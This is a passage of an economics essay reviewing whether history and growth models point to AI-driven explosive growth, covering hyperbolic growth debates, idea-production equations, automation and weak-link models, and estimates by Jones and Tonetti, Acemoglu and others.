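In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) found very little support for hyperbolic growth before the Industrial Revolution. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC go back to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. When he fitted the hyperbolic equation to population data up to 1700, the range for B was about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for plain exponential growth. Archaeological data, such as radiocarbon dates, did not show a clear hyperbola either. He concluded that one transition around the Industrial Revolution explains the evidence at least as well as thousands of years of acceleration.

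Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who favours the hyperbolic reading, debated this with Garfinkel in the comments on the essay and showed how much depends on the figure for AD 1. World output grew roughly fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. At that pace, it would have grown 13,000-fold in the ten thousand years before AD 1, which is far too much, so growth must have sped up at some point under farming. But if the population in AD 1 was 50% larger than estimated, output only about doubled by 1500. That pace would imply 100-fold growth over the earlier ten thousand years, not so far from De Long's estimate of 50-fold. An error of 50% in a Roman-era population estimate is quite possible, and Christiano provisionally accepted Garfinkel's point about these data.

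He still thought a smooth acceleration more likely. A model with three separate phases has more adjustable numbers, which makes a good fit less impressive. World growth has also risen gradually since 1500, the period with better data. Garfinkel replied that this period is hard to interpret because much of its population growth probably came from the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas, which could happen only once.

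A gradual rise in world growth can also hide sudden changes in individual countries. Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that countries industrialised at different times. If each one had jumped from slow to fast growth in a single decade, the world average would still have risen slowly over two centuries. Kremer's tests for a break in 1800 were inconclusive. He found none in his full sample, but could find one if he left out the data after 1960.

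Karnofsky (2021), in *A note on historical economic growth*, considers it undisputed that growth has been dramatically faster since industrialisation than before, whether it sped up smoothly or in one step.

### Why the acceleration stopped

World population clearly stopped following the hyperbola after about 1960. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extrapolated world population and announced that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, presumably as a joke. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote. At today's population of about eight billion, Kremer's estimate would imply population growth of more than 4% a year.

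Kremer's explanation, which keeps most of his theory, is that population takes time to catch up with technology, so incomes slowly rise, and once people are rich enough they have fewer children. In its 2021 report on explosive growth, Open Philanthropy dates this change to around 1880 in the leading economies. From then on, more output no longer meant more people, which broke the feedback between people and ideas. This would explain why growth at the frontier stopped speeding up at about the time the 2% trend began.

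Total output also departed from its hyperbolic trend. *Historical economic growth trends*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, finds that the data from 1300 to 1950 pointed to infinite output in the late twentieth century. Its figures show growth falling far behind that path and then slowing over the last fifty years. AI Impacts can't tell whether growth used to depend on the size of the economy or of the population. If it depended on population, the slowdown would be permanent unless something replaced the missing people, as some expect AI to do.

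Output can't become infinite, so the equation must also be wrong at some point in the future. Roodman doesn't think this is a reason to discard it. Many good equations in physics fail outside the range where they were tested, and inventions take time to spread, which is enough to keep output finite. He also tried a version in which growth uses up natural resources. It reproduces the long acceleration, but then output collapses. Equations that fit past acceleration well can therefore imply very different futures, and the date when output would become infinite is best understood as the latest point by which growth must depart from the equation.

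### Christiano's reply to the trend forecaster

In the blog post *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano based the case for acceleration on how long world output has taken to double. The doubling that ended in 1000 took a thousand years and the next one about 600. Later ones took 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, the last ending in 1975. Doublings since then have taken 20 years or more. Christiano thought the acceleration would probably resume, but he had little idea whether that would happen in 2025, 2045 or 2075.

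He admitted that extending such a curve is speculative, but thought it less speculative than assuming the slowdown of the last forty years will continue indefinitely. He wrote that having lived through a trend doesn't make it more reliable, but "just makes it feel more like common sense".

This is a fair objection to anyone who treats the recent trend as the neutral choice. But recent data are much more accurate than older data, and they come from a time when people already had small families, as they do now. The trend forecaster can also point to 150 years of steady growth in the leading economy, rather than just forty.

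A reader of Christiano's post objected that annual growth had fallen from about 6% to 3.5% since 1965, even though world output had doubled three times. Before then, apart from brief fluctuations, three doublings had always brought faster growth, so the reader suspected that growth rates may already have peaked.

In the later debate with Garfinkel, Christiano described his conclusion from history as "maybe, maybe not". He considered even that a large change from the common assumption that the future will resemble the recent past. The long record justifies that much uncertainty, because slow growth lasted for thousands of years before industrialisation ended it, so 150 years of steady growth don't guarantee that the present trend will last. But there are only one or two breaks of that size to learn from. The earlier one is too distant to measure, and industrialisation took so long to show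 up in world income that historians still disagree about when the break began.

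## How could a new technology raise the growth rate?

In Kremer's theory, the feedback between population and ideas stopped when people in rich countries began to have fewer children. Economists who think AI could cause another break in the growth trend mostly use the same theory but add machines that can do research. A richer economy could then build more of these machines, whatever happens to the birth rate.

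That alone doesn't guarantee faster growth, because ideas also get harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues showed. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

### The idea-production equation

Charles Jones proposed the standard equation for comparing the two effects in 1995. In the notation of Trammell and Korinek, it is

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β).

A is the level of technology, R is the number of researchers and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.4 if λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder research becomes as technology advances. Kremer's model is the special case where everyone does research, λ is 1 and β is 0.

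Now suppose the number of researchers grows at a steady rate n. Technology can grow at a constant rate only if the extra researchers exactly offset the extra difficulty, which means

λ × n = β × (growth rate of A)

and therefore

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × n.

For the American economy, λ/β is about a third, based on Bloom and colleagues' figures. So if research effort grows by 6% a year, technology improves by 2% a year. The economy tends to return to this rate. When technology improves faster than 2% a year, problems get harder faster than new researchers arrive, so progress slows. The opposite happens when technology improves more slowly.

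Doubling the number of researchers once has no lasting effect on the growth rate. Technology improves faster for a while, then returns to its old growth rate at a level about 26% higher than it would otherwise have reached (a factor of 2^(1/3)). If the number of researchers stops growing, the growth rate falls towards zero.

Economists call this "semi-endogenous" growth, because ideas come from within the model but lasting growth depends on a population that grows for outside reasons. In his 2021 Open Philanthropy report on explosive growth, Tom Davidson puts the probability that such models explain the recent steady trend at about 75%. He points out that the United Nations expects population growth to slow a lot this century, in which case these models predict slower income growth. The theory he thinks best explains the 2% trend therefore gives little reason to expect the trend to last.

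### When output can buy researchers

Suppose that machines take over research, while people still produce everything else. To keep the example simple, output is A × L, where L is a constant number of workers. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research machines, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives

growth rate of A = k × A^λ × A^(−β) = k × A^(λ−β),

where k is another constant. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as technology improves, because each advance pays for more than enough new machines to deal with the harder problems. If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls. Growth stays constant only if the two are equal.

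The table below shows an example on each side of this threshold. In both, growth starts at 2% and λ is 0.5. β is 1.5 in the first, which gives the American ratio of one third, and 0.25 in the second, which gives a ratio of 2.

| Years after automation | λ/β = 1/3: technology | Growth | λ/β = 2: technology | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 1 | 2% |
| 50 | 2 | 1% | 3.2 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 3 | 0.7% | 16 | 4% |
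| 150 | 4 | 0.5% | 256 | 8% |
| 180 | 4.6 | 0.4% | 10,000 | 20% |

With the lower ratio, technology improves by the same amount each year, which is Philippon's additive growth. With the higher ratio, growth accelerates but takes a century to reach 4%, so an economy can pass the threshold several generations before anyone notices much change.

The wait would be shorter if machine researchers were numerous from the start. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. This computing capacity has been doubling about every ten months. If all of it went into research and kept growing at that pace, total research effort would reach 16 times today's human effort in a little over three years.

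If λ is 0.5, multiplying effort by 16 quadruples the rate of progress, so growth in both examples would start at 8% instead of 2%. Below the threshold, it would fall back to 2% after about 38 years and keep falling. Above the threshold, it would reach 20% after 30 years.

### Four effects on growth

People who say that AI will "raise growth" may mean any of four things. The equation can produce all of them:

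| Effect | Example | What happens to growth |
|---|---|---|
| One-time rise in the level of income | The number of human researchers doubles once | Returns to its old rate, with technology 26% more advanced |
| Faster growth for a few decades | Machines take over research; λ/β is 1/3 and population is constant | Jumps to 8%, then is back at 2% after about 38 years |
| Permanently higher rate | The same, but population grows by 1% a year | Eventually settles at 0.5% instead of 0.33% |
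| Explosive growth | Machines take over research; λ/β is 2 | Reaches 20% after 30 years and continues to rise |

A permanently higher growth rate can still be low, as the example of a growing population shows. A temporary surge could matter much more to people alive at the time. After 38 years of it, technology would be four times as advanced, compared with about twice as advanced after steady growth of 2% a year.

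A surge might also become permanent. Trammell and Korinek point out that faster research would bring forward the invention of machines that can do all other work. If so, those machines might arrive before the surge fades and keep growth high.

### Why replacing workers is different

Automated research is only half of the theory, and for the other half it helps to look at what earlier machines did. In the formula for output that Philippon uses,

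Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α),

K is capital and α is about 0.3, so doubling the number of machines without adding people to use them raises output by only 23%. Each further doubling costs twice as much as the last and adds another 23%. An economy can't keep growing this way, because investment grows more slowly than the cost of maintaining the machines.

Tractors and computers made each worker more productive, but they still needed workers, and nobody can produce more workers by investing. A machine that can do a person's whole job removes this limit, because twice as many machines can produce twice as much. In Trammell and Korinek's simplest version, output becomes A × K, where K is the value of the machines and A is the yearly output per dollar of machines. Before subtracting wear and tear, the growth rate is A times the share of output that people invest, even if nobody has a new idea. If a machine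 produces a third of its own value each year and people invest 20% of output, the economy grows by nearly 7% a year before wear and tear. If technology also improves, A rises and so does the growth rate.

Land and natural resources would still be limited. Trammell and Korinek suppose that these earn a fixed 5% of income. Full automation would then raise capital's share from 33% to 95% and make steady growth about 13 times as fast. An economy that had grown at 2% a year would grow at nearly 27%, even if technology improved no faster than before. That is just short of the 30% a year that Davidson counts as explosive. Because the growth rate would be constant, output would never become infinite.

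The same theory can explain why automation has continued for so long without breaking the trend. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built a model, which Trammell and Korinek describe, in which output requires many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another. As machines take over some tasks, people concentrate on the rest, so each time the number of remaining tasks halves, twice as many people can work on each one. If machines take over the same fraction of the remaining tasks every year, output grows at a steady rate. For example, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks a year produces 2% growth. Growth stays steady in this model only if some tasks always remain for people.

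Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh found that the change could come before machines can do every task. If automation moves faster than the economy can build machines, there are too few machines for all the tasks they could do, so people still do some of those tasks alongside them. Another machine then adds to output in the same way as another worker, and building more machines is enough to drive growth.

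In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages rise at first, then fall and stay low once machines and people have become interchangeable. Trammell and Korinek consider the initial rise robust but are less sure about the fall, because it depends on parts of the calibration that the data can't determine.

### When machines do both

The two halves of the theory reinforce each other, as Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, show with a short formula. Let K include AI workers as well as ordinary machines, so that output is A × K^α, with α now higher than 0.3. Since K grows in line with output, it is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Using K as the research input in the idea-production equation gives

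growth rate of A = k × A^(λ/(1−α) − β).

Growth accelerates if the exponent is positive, which means

α + λ/β > 1.

In the earlier example, where output was A × L, α was 0, so research alone had to pass the threshold. When machines also do ordinary work, additional output is used to build more machines, which produce still more output, so research needs to contribute less.

Erdil and Besiroglu use Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 0.32 for λ/β, so growth accelerates if α is above 0.68. If machines took over research but α stayed at 0.3, α + λ/β would be 0.62, well below the 1 needed for acceleration. If machines could do all work, α should be close to 1, because doubling the number of factories and AI workers should roughly double output.

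Another argument for faster growth doesn't depend on new ideas. A common estimate is that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ calculations per second. At 2023 prices, hardware with that much computing power cost about $15,000 per AI worker. If AI software used computing power as efficiently as the brain does, an economy that invested 20% of its output could grow by more than 30% a year just by adding workers and equipment.

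Twenty percent is an ordinary investment rate for a rich country, but the claim depends heavily on the cost of an AI worker. If each one cost $45,000, the economy would have to invest about 43% of output. The calculation also assumes that depreciation is small compared with 30% a year, which seems optimistic for computer chips that last only a few years.

Their remaining argument is that if machines took over many tasks in a short period, output could jump enough to make growth explosive for a while, even if it later slowed. After considering nine counterarguments, including regulation and shortages of land and energy, they put the odds of "widespread automation and subsequent explosive growth" by 2100 at about even.

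Others have repeated such probabilities with different meanings. The 2023 edition of Trammell and Korinek's review describes the 50% as the chance of explosive growth if human-level AI arrives this century. On that reading, a 70% chance of arrival would imply only a 35% chance of explosive growth overall. Davidson's estimate has also been described in different ways. Erdil and Besiroglu report that he tentatively gave a 30% chance of explosive growth this century if AI becomes advanced enough. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) describes a figure of over 30% as the chance that human-level AI arrives in time for such growth by 2100.

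### How quickly do ideas get harder to find?

The ratio λ/β matters so much in these models that it is worth looking at more than one estimate. Trammell and Korinek collect several:

| Field | λ/β |
|---|---|
| American economy as a whole | about 1/3 |
| The same, allowing for lower average ability as more people became researchers | about 3/5 |
| Software, including AI | above 1 |
| Semiconductors | about 5 |

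The semiconductor figure comes from the same history that was evidence against Kurzweil's law because human research effort had to grow so much to keep chips improving. But chips improved about five times as fast as that effort grew. If chips could do the research, their improvement would supply far more research effort than the next generation needed.

This assumes that the chip industry benefited little from advances elsewhere. If much of its progress came from ideas in physics, chemistry or software, the true ratio is lower.

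Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* uses similar reasoning to give rough probabilities that each of three feedback loops could sustain accelerating AI progress without the others: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. The loops would work at different speeds, because a company can install better software in a day but a new chip factory takes years to build.

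The ratios could also change once machines do the research. An organisation that buys more computing power can build a single larger system, whereas hiring more scientists adds separate brains that communicate slowly. The organisation can also copy its best AI researcher, while a growing human workforce has to include less able people. Both differences would make extra research effort more valuable than it was in the past.

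But some experiments can't start until others have finished, which may limit progress no matter how many researchers there are. Useful knowledge may also come from making and using products, in which case even millions of virtual scientists would have to wait for the rest of the economy. Companies might also invest less in research if they expected a rival to overtake each invention almost immediately. Aghion, Jones and Jones give an example where automating part of the research process lowers growth for this reason.

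### Can AI research sustain itself?

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. But in the idea-production equation, each improvement also makes the next one harder to find, so an explosion happens only if the machines' ability to find improvements grows faster than the difficulty of finding them.

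In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add up the feedback between several kinds of research and the rest of the economy. Their column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains the results. If AI took over the same share of tasks in every sector, including research, a share of 8% would double the steady growth rate, and a share of only 13% would make growth explosive. Automating a task in hardware research would move the economy about ten times as far towards that threshold as automating one in the production of ordinary goods. In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere, and output becomes infinite within six years.

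These thresholds are so low because the model has no bottlenecks. It assumes that machines can always make up for slow progress in the tasks people still do. That seems too generous, because growth has not exploded since 1950 even though machines have taken over about 2% of the remaining human tasks each year, or 13% every seven years, by Jones and Tonetti's estimate. Davidson and colleagues believe bottlenecks are important, and find that explosive growth is still possible with them, but only if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. Even without bottlenecks, an economy only just past the threshold could take many decades to accelerate.

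Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, look more closely at AI research alone. They ask when AI progress would speed up with the number of people and the amount of computing power held constant. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research) × (effect of better algorithms on capability) > 1.

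They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. They use 1 for the return to research, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, and 6.5 for the effect of better algorithms on capability. With these values, AI progress would sustain itself if each additional point on the index raised research effort by at least 15%.

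In this loop, a one-point rise in the index raises research effort by 15%, which eventually makes algorithms 15% more efficient and adds about one more point. If a point raised research effort by only 9%, the next round would add a little under 0.6 of a point, the round after that about a third, and the total gain would level off at somewhat more than two points.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the gain from recent AI at roughly 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025 whose effect on programmers' productivity was unclear. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

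The 9% figure is less securely below the 15% threshold than it looks. It is an average, and if the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those was worth 19%, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, which would lower the threshold to about 7% if research inputs still tripled.

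Other errors could make the feedback weaker than estimated. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would be worth only about 4% per point. AI that speeds up programming speeds up research less, because research also needs computing power for experiments. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

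Counting research effort in a single number may also hide differences in what researchers can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises models that let quantity replace quality without limit, because they imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than one of the field's best researchers. The paper separates the share of research tasks AI can do from how cheaply it does them. Making AI cheaper helps only with the tasks it can already do.

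Even research that sustains itself for a while can run into a bottleneck. Suppose that training an AI system takes two steps, each using half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. However much it improves that step, the total computing power needed will never fall by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI progress accelerates until the part that AI can't improve limits it.

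Faster AI progress would not necessarily mean faster economic growth. AI systems could become extremely good at improving algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the result, without getting much better at running a hospital or a building site. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

The speed of AI progress isn't a reliable sign of feedback either. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), AI research can start to amplify itself before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid without this feedback, for example because companies are spending more.

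### The knife-edge objection

Samuel Hammond objects in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) that explosive growth follows too easily from the assumptions of these models. If output is A × K^α, where A is technology and K is capital, and technology stays constant, growth is steady only if α is exactly 1. If α is slightly lower, growth eventually fades, and if it is slightly higher, output becomes infinite in a finite time. Economists call this a knife-edge condition and usually distrust models that need one.

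The objection is weaker over the next few decades than over the very long run. If α is 0.95, which is on the "fading" side of the knife edge, growth that starts at 10% would still be about 7% after 80 years, when output would be about 700 times its starting level.

Once research is included, Erdil and Besiroglu's argument works for any α above 0.68, not only for α equal to 1. Hammond accepts the arithmetic but doubts the estimate behind it, a return to research of 0.32. He argues that falling research productivity undercuts the forecast, but the estimate already allows for that. His better point is that Bloom and colleagues measured the return under past conditions. He expects it to fall towards zero as AI researchers multiply, unless there is a major breakthrough. If it fell to 0.16, α would have to be above 0.84, and at zero α would have to be exactly 1.

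He also doubts that increasing returns in one industry lead to increasing returns in the whole economy. A pizzeria might use its profits to make pizza ever more cheaply, but eventually people want hamburgers, and ideas about pizza don't necessarily help to make them. In some newer growth models, research spreads over more and more products in this way, so a larger economy doesn't grow faster.

Two years earlier, Davidson's Open Philanthropy report had raised a different problem, which is that steady exponential growth usually needs a knife edge too. The economist Jakub Growiec proved this in 2007 for a wide class of models that try to explain growth. In the first example above, the growth rate stayed constant only if λ exactly equaled β. With human researchers, it stays constant only if their number grows at a constant rate forever. So a forecaster who rejects explosive growth because it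 rests on a knife edge can't use most of these models to defend a forecast of 2% growth.

One possible exception is a 2020 model by the economist Pietro Peretto, in which new companies enter the market at just the rate needed to keep growth steady, because each one spreads research more thinly. Davidson took this as a small reason to expect steady growth. But he noted that the model requires the number of companies to grow faster than the population, and that output would become infinite if a government banned new companies.

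Hammond doesn't expect growth to stay at 2%. He agrees with Philippon that productivity grows by roughly equal amounts between major inventions, and he thinks AI will make those amounts larger. Growth could speed up dramatically for a time as AI spreads through one industry after another, though he finds it hard to imagine sustained growth of 30% a year. He expects automated research to stay below the equation's threshold.

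## What could keep growth near its trend, or below it?

Davidson and colleagues' low thresholds for explosive growth depend on leaving out bottlenecks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to disagreement about bottlenecks. Economists tend to expect a few slow tasks to hold back everything else.

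Growth may also stay near 2% because firms may need decades to reorganise around AI. Growth may also be about to slow for reasons unrelated to AI, in which case AI would have to contribute a lot just to keep growth on trend.

### Weak links and Baumol's cost disease

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had become brittle in the cold, even though its other parts worked. Partly inspired by this accident, Kremer published a theory in 1993 in which the worst-performed task limits the value of the whole product. Jones calls such tasks weak links. For example, Apple has to design, manufacture, market and sell an iPhone, and failing at any of these steps can destroy much of the phone's value.

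Jones uses radiology as an example from AI. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones points out that there are more radiologists today, and that they earn more, because they do more than read scans. When a machine speeds up one part of a job, the remaining parts can become more valuable.

The economist William Baumol described a related effect in the 1960s. A string quartet needs as many players as it did two centuries ago, and they take just as long to play a piece. Musicians' wages have risen anyway, because they could otherwise leave for better-paid jobs. Live music has therefore become expensive compared with factory goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and they see it in teaching and nursing too.

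Uneven productivity growth can slow overall growth because workers and spending shift towards the industries that improve least. Suppose that half of all workers make goods, where productivity rises by 4% a year, and half provide care, where it doesn't rise at all. Output per worker grows by 2% a year at first. If people want goods and care in fixed proportions, workers have to move from factories into care as goods take less labour to make. After 50 years, 88% of workers provide care and growth has fallen to 0.5% a year, although factory productivity is still rising by 4% a year.

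American growth did not fade like this. On Jones and Tonetti's accounting, that is because machines kept taking over new tasks.

### What free software would be worth

Jones and Tonetti also work out how much the economy would gain if machines did some tasks for nothing. Suppose that output Y depends on two groups of tasks, X and Z. Let σ be the elasticity of substitution between them, and write p for (1 − σ)/σ. Then

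Y^(−p) = a × X^(−p) + b × Z^(−p),

where a and b are constants and σ is below 1, which makes p positive. In competitive markets, each group's share of income equals its share of the right-hand side. If X earns the share s, the Z term must be (1 − s) × Y^(−p).

Now let machines do the X tasks in unlimited amounts while Z stays the same. X^(−p) falls to zero, so the new level of output Y′ satisfies

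Y′^(−p) = (1 − s) × Y^(−p),

and therefore

Y′/Y = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ)).

Here are the gains in output for different values of s and σ:

| Elasticity σ | Software is free (2% of income) | A third of the economy is free | Half of the economy is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 700% |

Making software free would hardly matter at any of these values of σ. But the gain from automating half the economy ranges from 19% to 700%, and it grows without limit as σ approaches 1.

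According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones estimates that GDP would rise by 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which he puts at half of the economy's inputs. The formula gives the same figure when σ is 0.2, but with σ at 0.5, GDP would double. In March, Jones and Tonetti counted cognitive work as a third of the economy, set σ at 0.3 and reported a gain of 18%, though the formula gives 19%. In their January draft, they set σ at 0.5 and reported a gain of 50%.

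Even a 19% gain, spread over twenty years, would add almost 0.9 percentage points to annual growth, raising a 2% trend forecast to about 2.9%.

The formula also assumes that people who lose their tasks to machines do nothing else. If all the workers and other resources freed from the automated half of the economy moved to the other half and were equally productive there, each remaining task would get twice the resources, and output would multiply by (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ)). With σ at 0.2, that is a factor of 2.4 instead of 1.19. Some workers would be less productive in the remaining tasks, so the true gain should be between these two figures, which is a very wide range.

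### How hard are tasks to replace?

Jones and Tonetti lowered σ between the two drafts. In January they cited surveys with a median estimate of about 0.5, and in March they cited a mean estimate of 0.3 from one of the same surveys.

Most of this research measures how easily capital as a whole replaces labour as a whole, and recent estimates range from about 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as an upper limit because firms automate more tasks when wages rise, which makes labour look easier to replace than it would be if the list of automated tasks were fixed. This is a good reason to choose a lower number, but it doesn't show how much lower. The falling share of income that goes to computers doesn't narrow the range either, because it is consistent with any value below 1.

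All these estimates come from a period when people did most of the thinking. Nobody has yet been able to measure how well an economy performs when thinking is abundant and physical work is scarce.

### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

The formula describes automating a set of tasks only once. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, machines keep taking over tasks in both research and production, so output and ideas reinforce each other, as in the models of explosive growth. People also move to the tasks that remain.

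The March version uses an elasticity of 0.3 and Bloom and colleagues' estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find. It assumes that population grows by 1% a year and that the economy invests 20% of its output. The shares of tasks done by machines, 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023, are ChatGPT's estimates. People get 0.5% better at their tasks each year, a figure that Jones and Tonetti chose "via introspection".

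They run the model at two speeds. In the slow scenario, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as in American private business since 1950. In the fast one, the gap is 9.5 points, as in the computer industry. The newest results are in slides that Jones presented in May 2026:

| Scenario | Year | Growth per year | Income compared with the 2% trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation continues as in the past | 2040 | 2.3% | 1.04 times |
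| | 2060 | 2.6% | 1.15 times |
| | 2080 | 3.0% | 1.38 times |
| All machines improve like computers | 2030 | 7.3% | 1.5 times |
| | 2040 | 13.0% | 3.2 times |

In the slow scenario, the trend forecast would do well for decades. The 2% forecast for 2040 would be only 4% too low, an error that one recession could offset. In the fast scenario, the trend forecast fails within ten years. In the March version, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

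But the fast scenario's dates are already wrong. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.7% a year, a rate the United States has reached since then only in the rebound after the pandemic. It makes more sense to count the scenario's years from the start of the speed-up, if one happens.

Jones and Tonetti also vary what happens to the last few tasks. If people always keep the last 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve, but if machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. In the slow scenario, these paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Someone forecasting income in 2060 therefore doesn't need to know whether machines will ever do everything, provided that automation continues at its historical pace.

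That proviso matters a great deal. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti added a one-time 25% increase in research productivity to the automation already in the model, which raised income in 2040 from 4% to 22% above trend. A 25% increase would be modest for AI that can do research.

The slow scenario is also close to a threshold. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback in a number Φ, and as long as Φ is below 1, the long-run growth rate is

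Φ × n / (1 − Φ),

where n is population growth. In March, Φ came out at 0.95, so with n at 1% the economy would very gradually approach growth of 19% a year. If Φ were 0.8, it would settle at 4%. In January, with the higher elasticity, Φ was 1.4 and growth eventually exploded. The simulations give fairly consistent results for the next few decades, but small changes to the inputs lead to completely different economies in the long run.

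### McCluskey's criticism

Peter McCluskey argued in July 2026 on his blog Bayesian Investor that even Jones's fast scenario is too slow. He expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's figures.

The main disagreement is about robots. McCluskey thinks robots will be able to do general labour as well as a typical person by around 2030, and he reads the slow scenario as delaying this until the 2040s or later. Jones and Tonetti list work they expect people to keep for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring a renovated building. McCluskey expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that economic growth requires.

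He also distrusts the historical automation rate. He thinks AI crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when systems began to transfer what they had learned from one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, which may be too early to show the effect.

The case for robots by 2030 is the weakest part of his argument. He relies on METR's measurements, which show AI completing longer and longer tasks on computers, and claims that the same pattern will hold for physical work. Some recent robots are surprisingly dexterous, but self-driving cars are a reason for caution. Jones notes that their development has taken more than twenty years since the 2005 desert race run by DARPA, the American defence research agency.

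McCluskey also argues that σ will cease to matter once the weak links are no longer human labour. This is partly right. If energy is the scarce input, machines can build more power stations, whereas they can't increase the number of human workers. But σ would still determine how much an energy shortage reduces output until the power stations are ready.

Firms may also be able to reorganise production around a bottleneck. Jones and Tonetti's model has a fixed list of tasks, though the way of doing each one can change. Tilling the soil, for example, is the same task whether a farmer does it by hand, with an ox or with a satellite-guided tractor. In the model, a firm can't redesign its work so that it needs less of the slow task.

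Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, study a simple form of reorganisation, in which firms group consecutive steps into chains that AI completes without a person in between. A firm may then give AI a step that a person would do better, because avoiding the handoffs is worth more than the lost quality. In their model, the gains from better AI are uneven, because an improvement might do little until it allows a firm to hand over a whole chain.

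Even if production can't be reorganised, weak links may only delay explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu consider slow automation one of the better objections to explosive growth, but they think it is unlikely to prevent such growth, because automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks. If machines take over one percentage point of the original tasks each year at no cost, people move to the remaining tasks, and σ is 0.2, then going from 50% of tasks left to 49% raises output by 2.6%, while going from 2% to 1% multiplies it by 2.4. So if full automation is possible, weak links are a much better reason to forecast trend growth for 2040 than for 2100.

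### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated AI's effect over just ten years in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), without trying to predict full automation. He used Hulten's theorem, which here comes down to a multiplication:

TFP gain = exposed share × profitable share × cost saving.

About 20% of American work, weighted by wages, consists of tasks that AI could do or help with. Based on a study of computer vision, Acemoglu assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of this work within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. Experiments with writing and customer support suggested that AI saves about 27% of labour costs. Labour is a little over half of total costs, so he put the overall saving at 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a TFP gain of about 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

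Each step is reasonable, but small changes to the steps compound. If AI could help with half of all work, using it were profitable for half of that work, and the saving were 30%, TFP would rise by 7.5%, or about 0.7 points a year. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's choices, also arrived at 0.7 points.

The profitable share is especially uncertain because it depends on firm size and the price of computing. Training a vision system to inspect products costs about the same whether a factory makes a thousand of them or a million. *AI and Scale* (2026), a paper published by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, includes these fixed costs and projects that computer vision automation will reach 23% of firms, employing 60% of workers, by 2035.

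Acemoglu took his estimate of AI's cost savings from experiments with early chatbots and applied it to a whole decade. His calculation also leaves out faster research and new products. The result is useful for judging the effect of 2023's AI once firms have adopted it, but it is a poor guide to the effect of AI that keeps improving.

### Forty years of electrification

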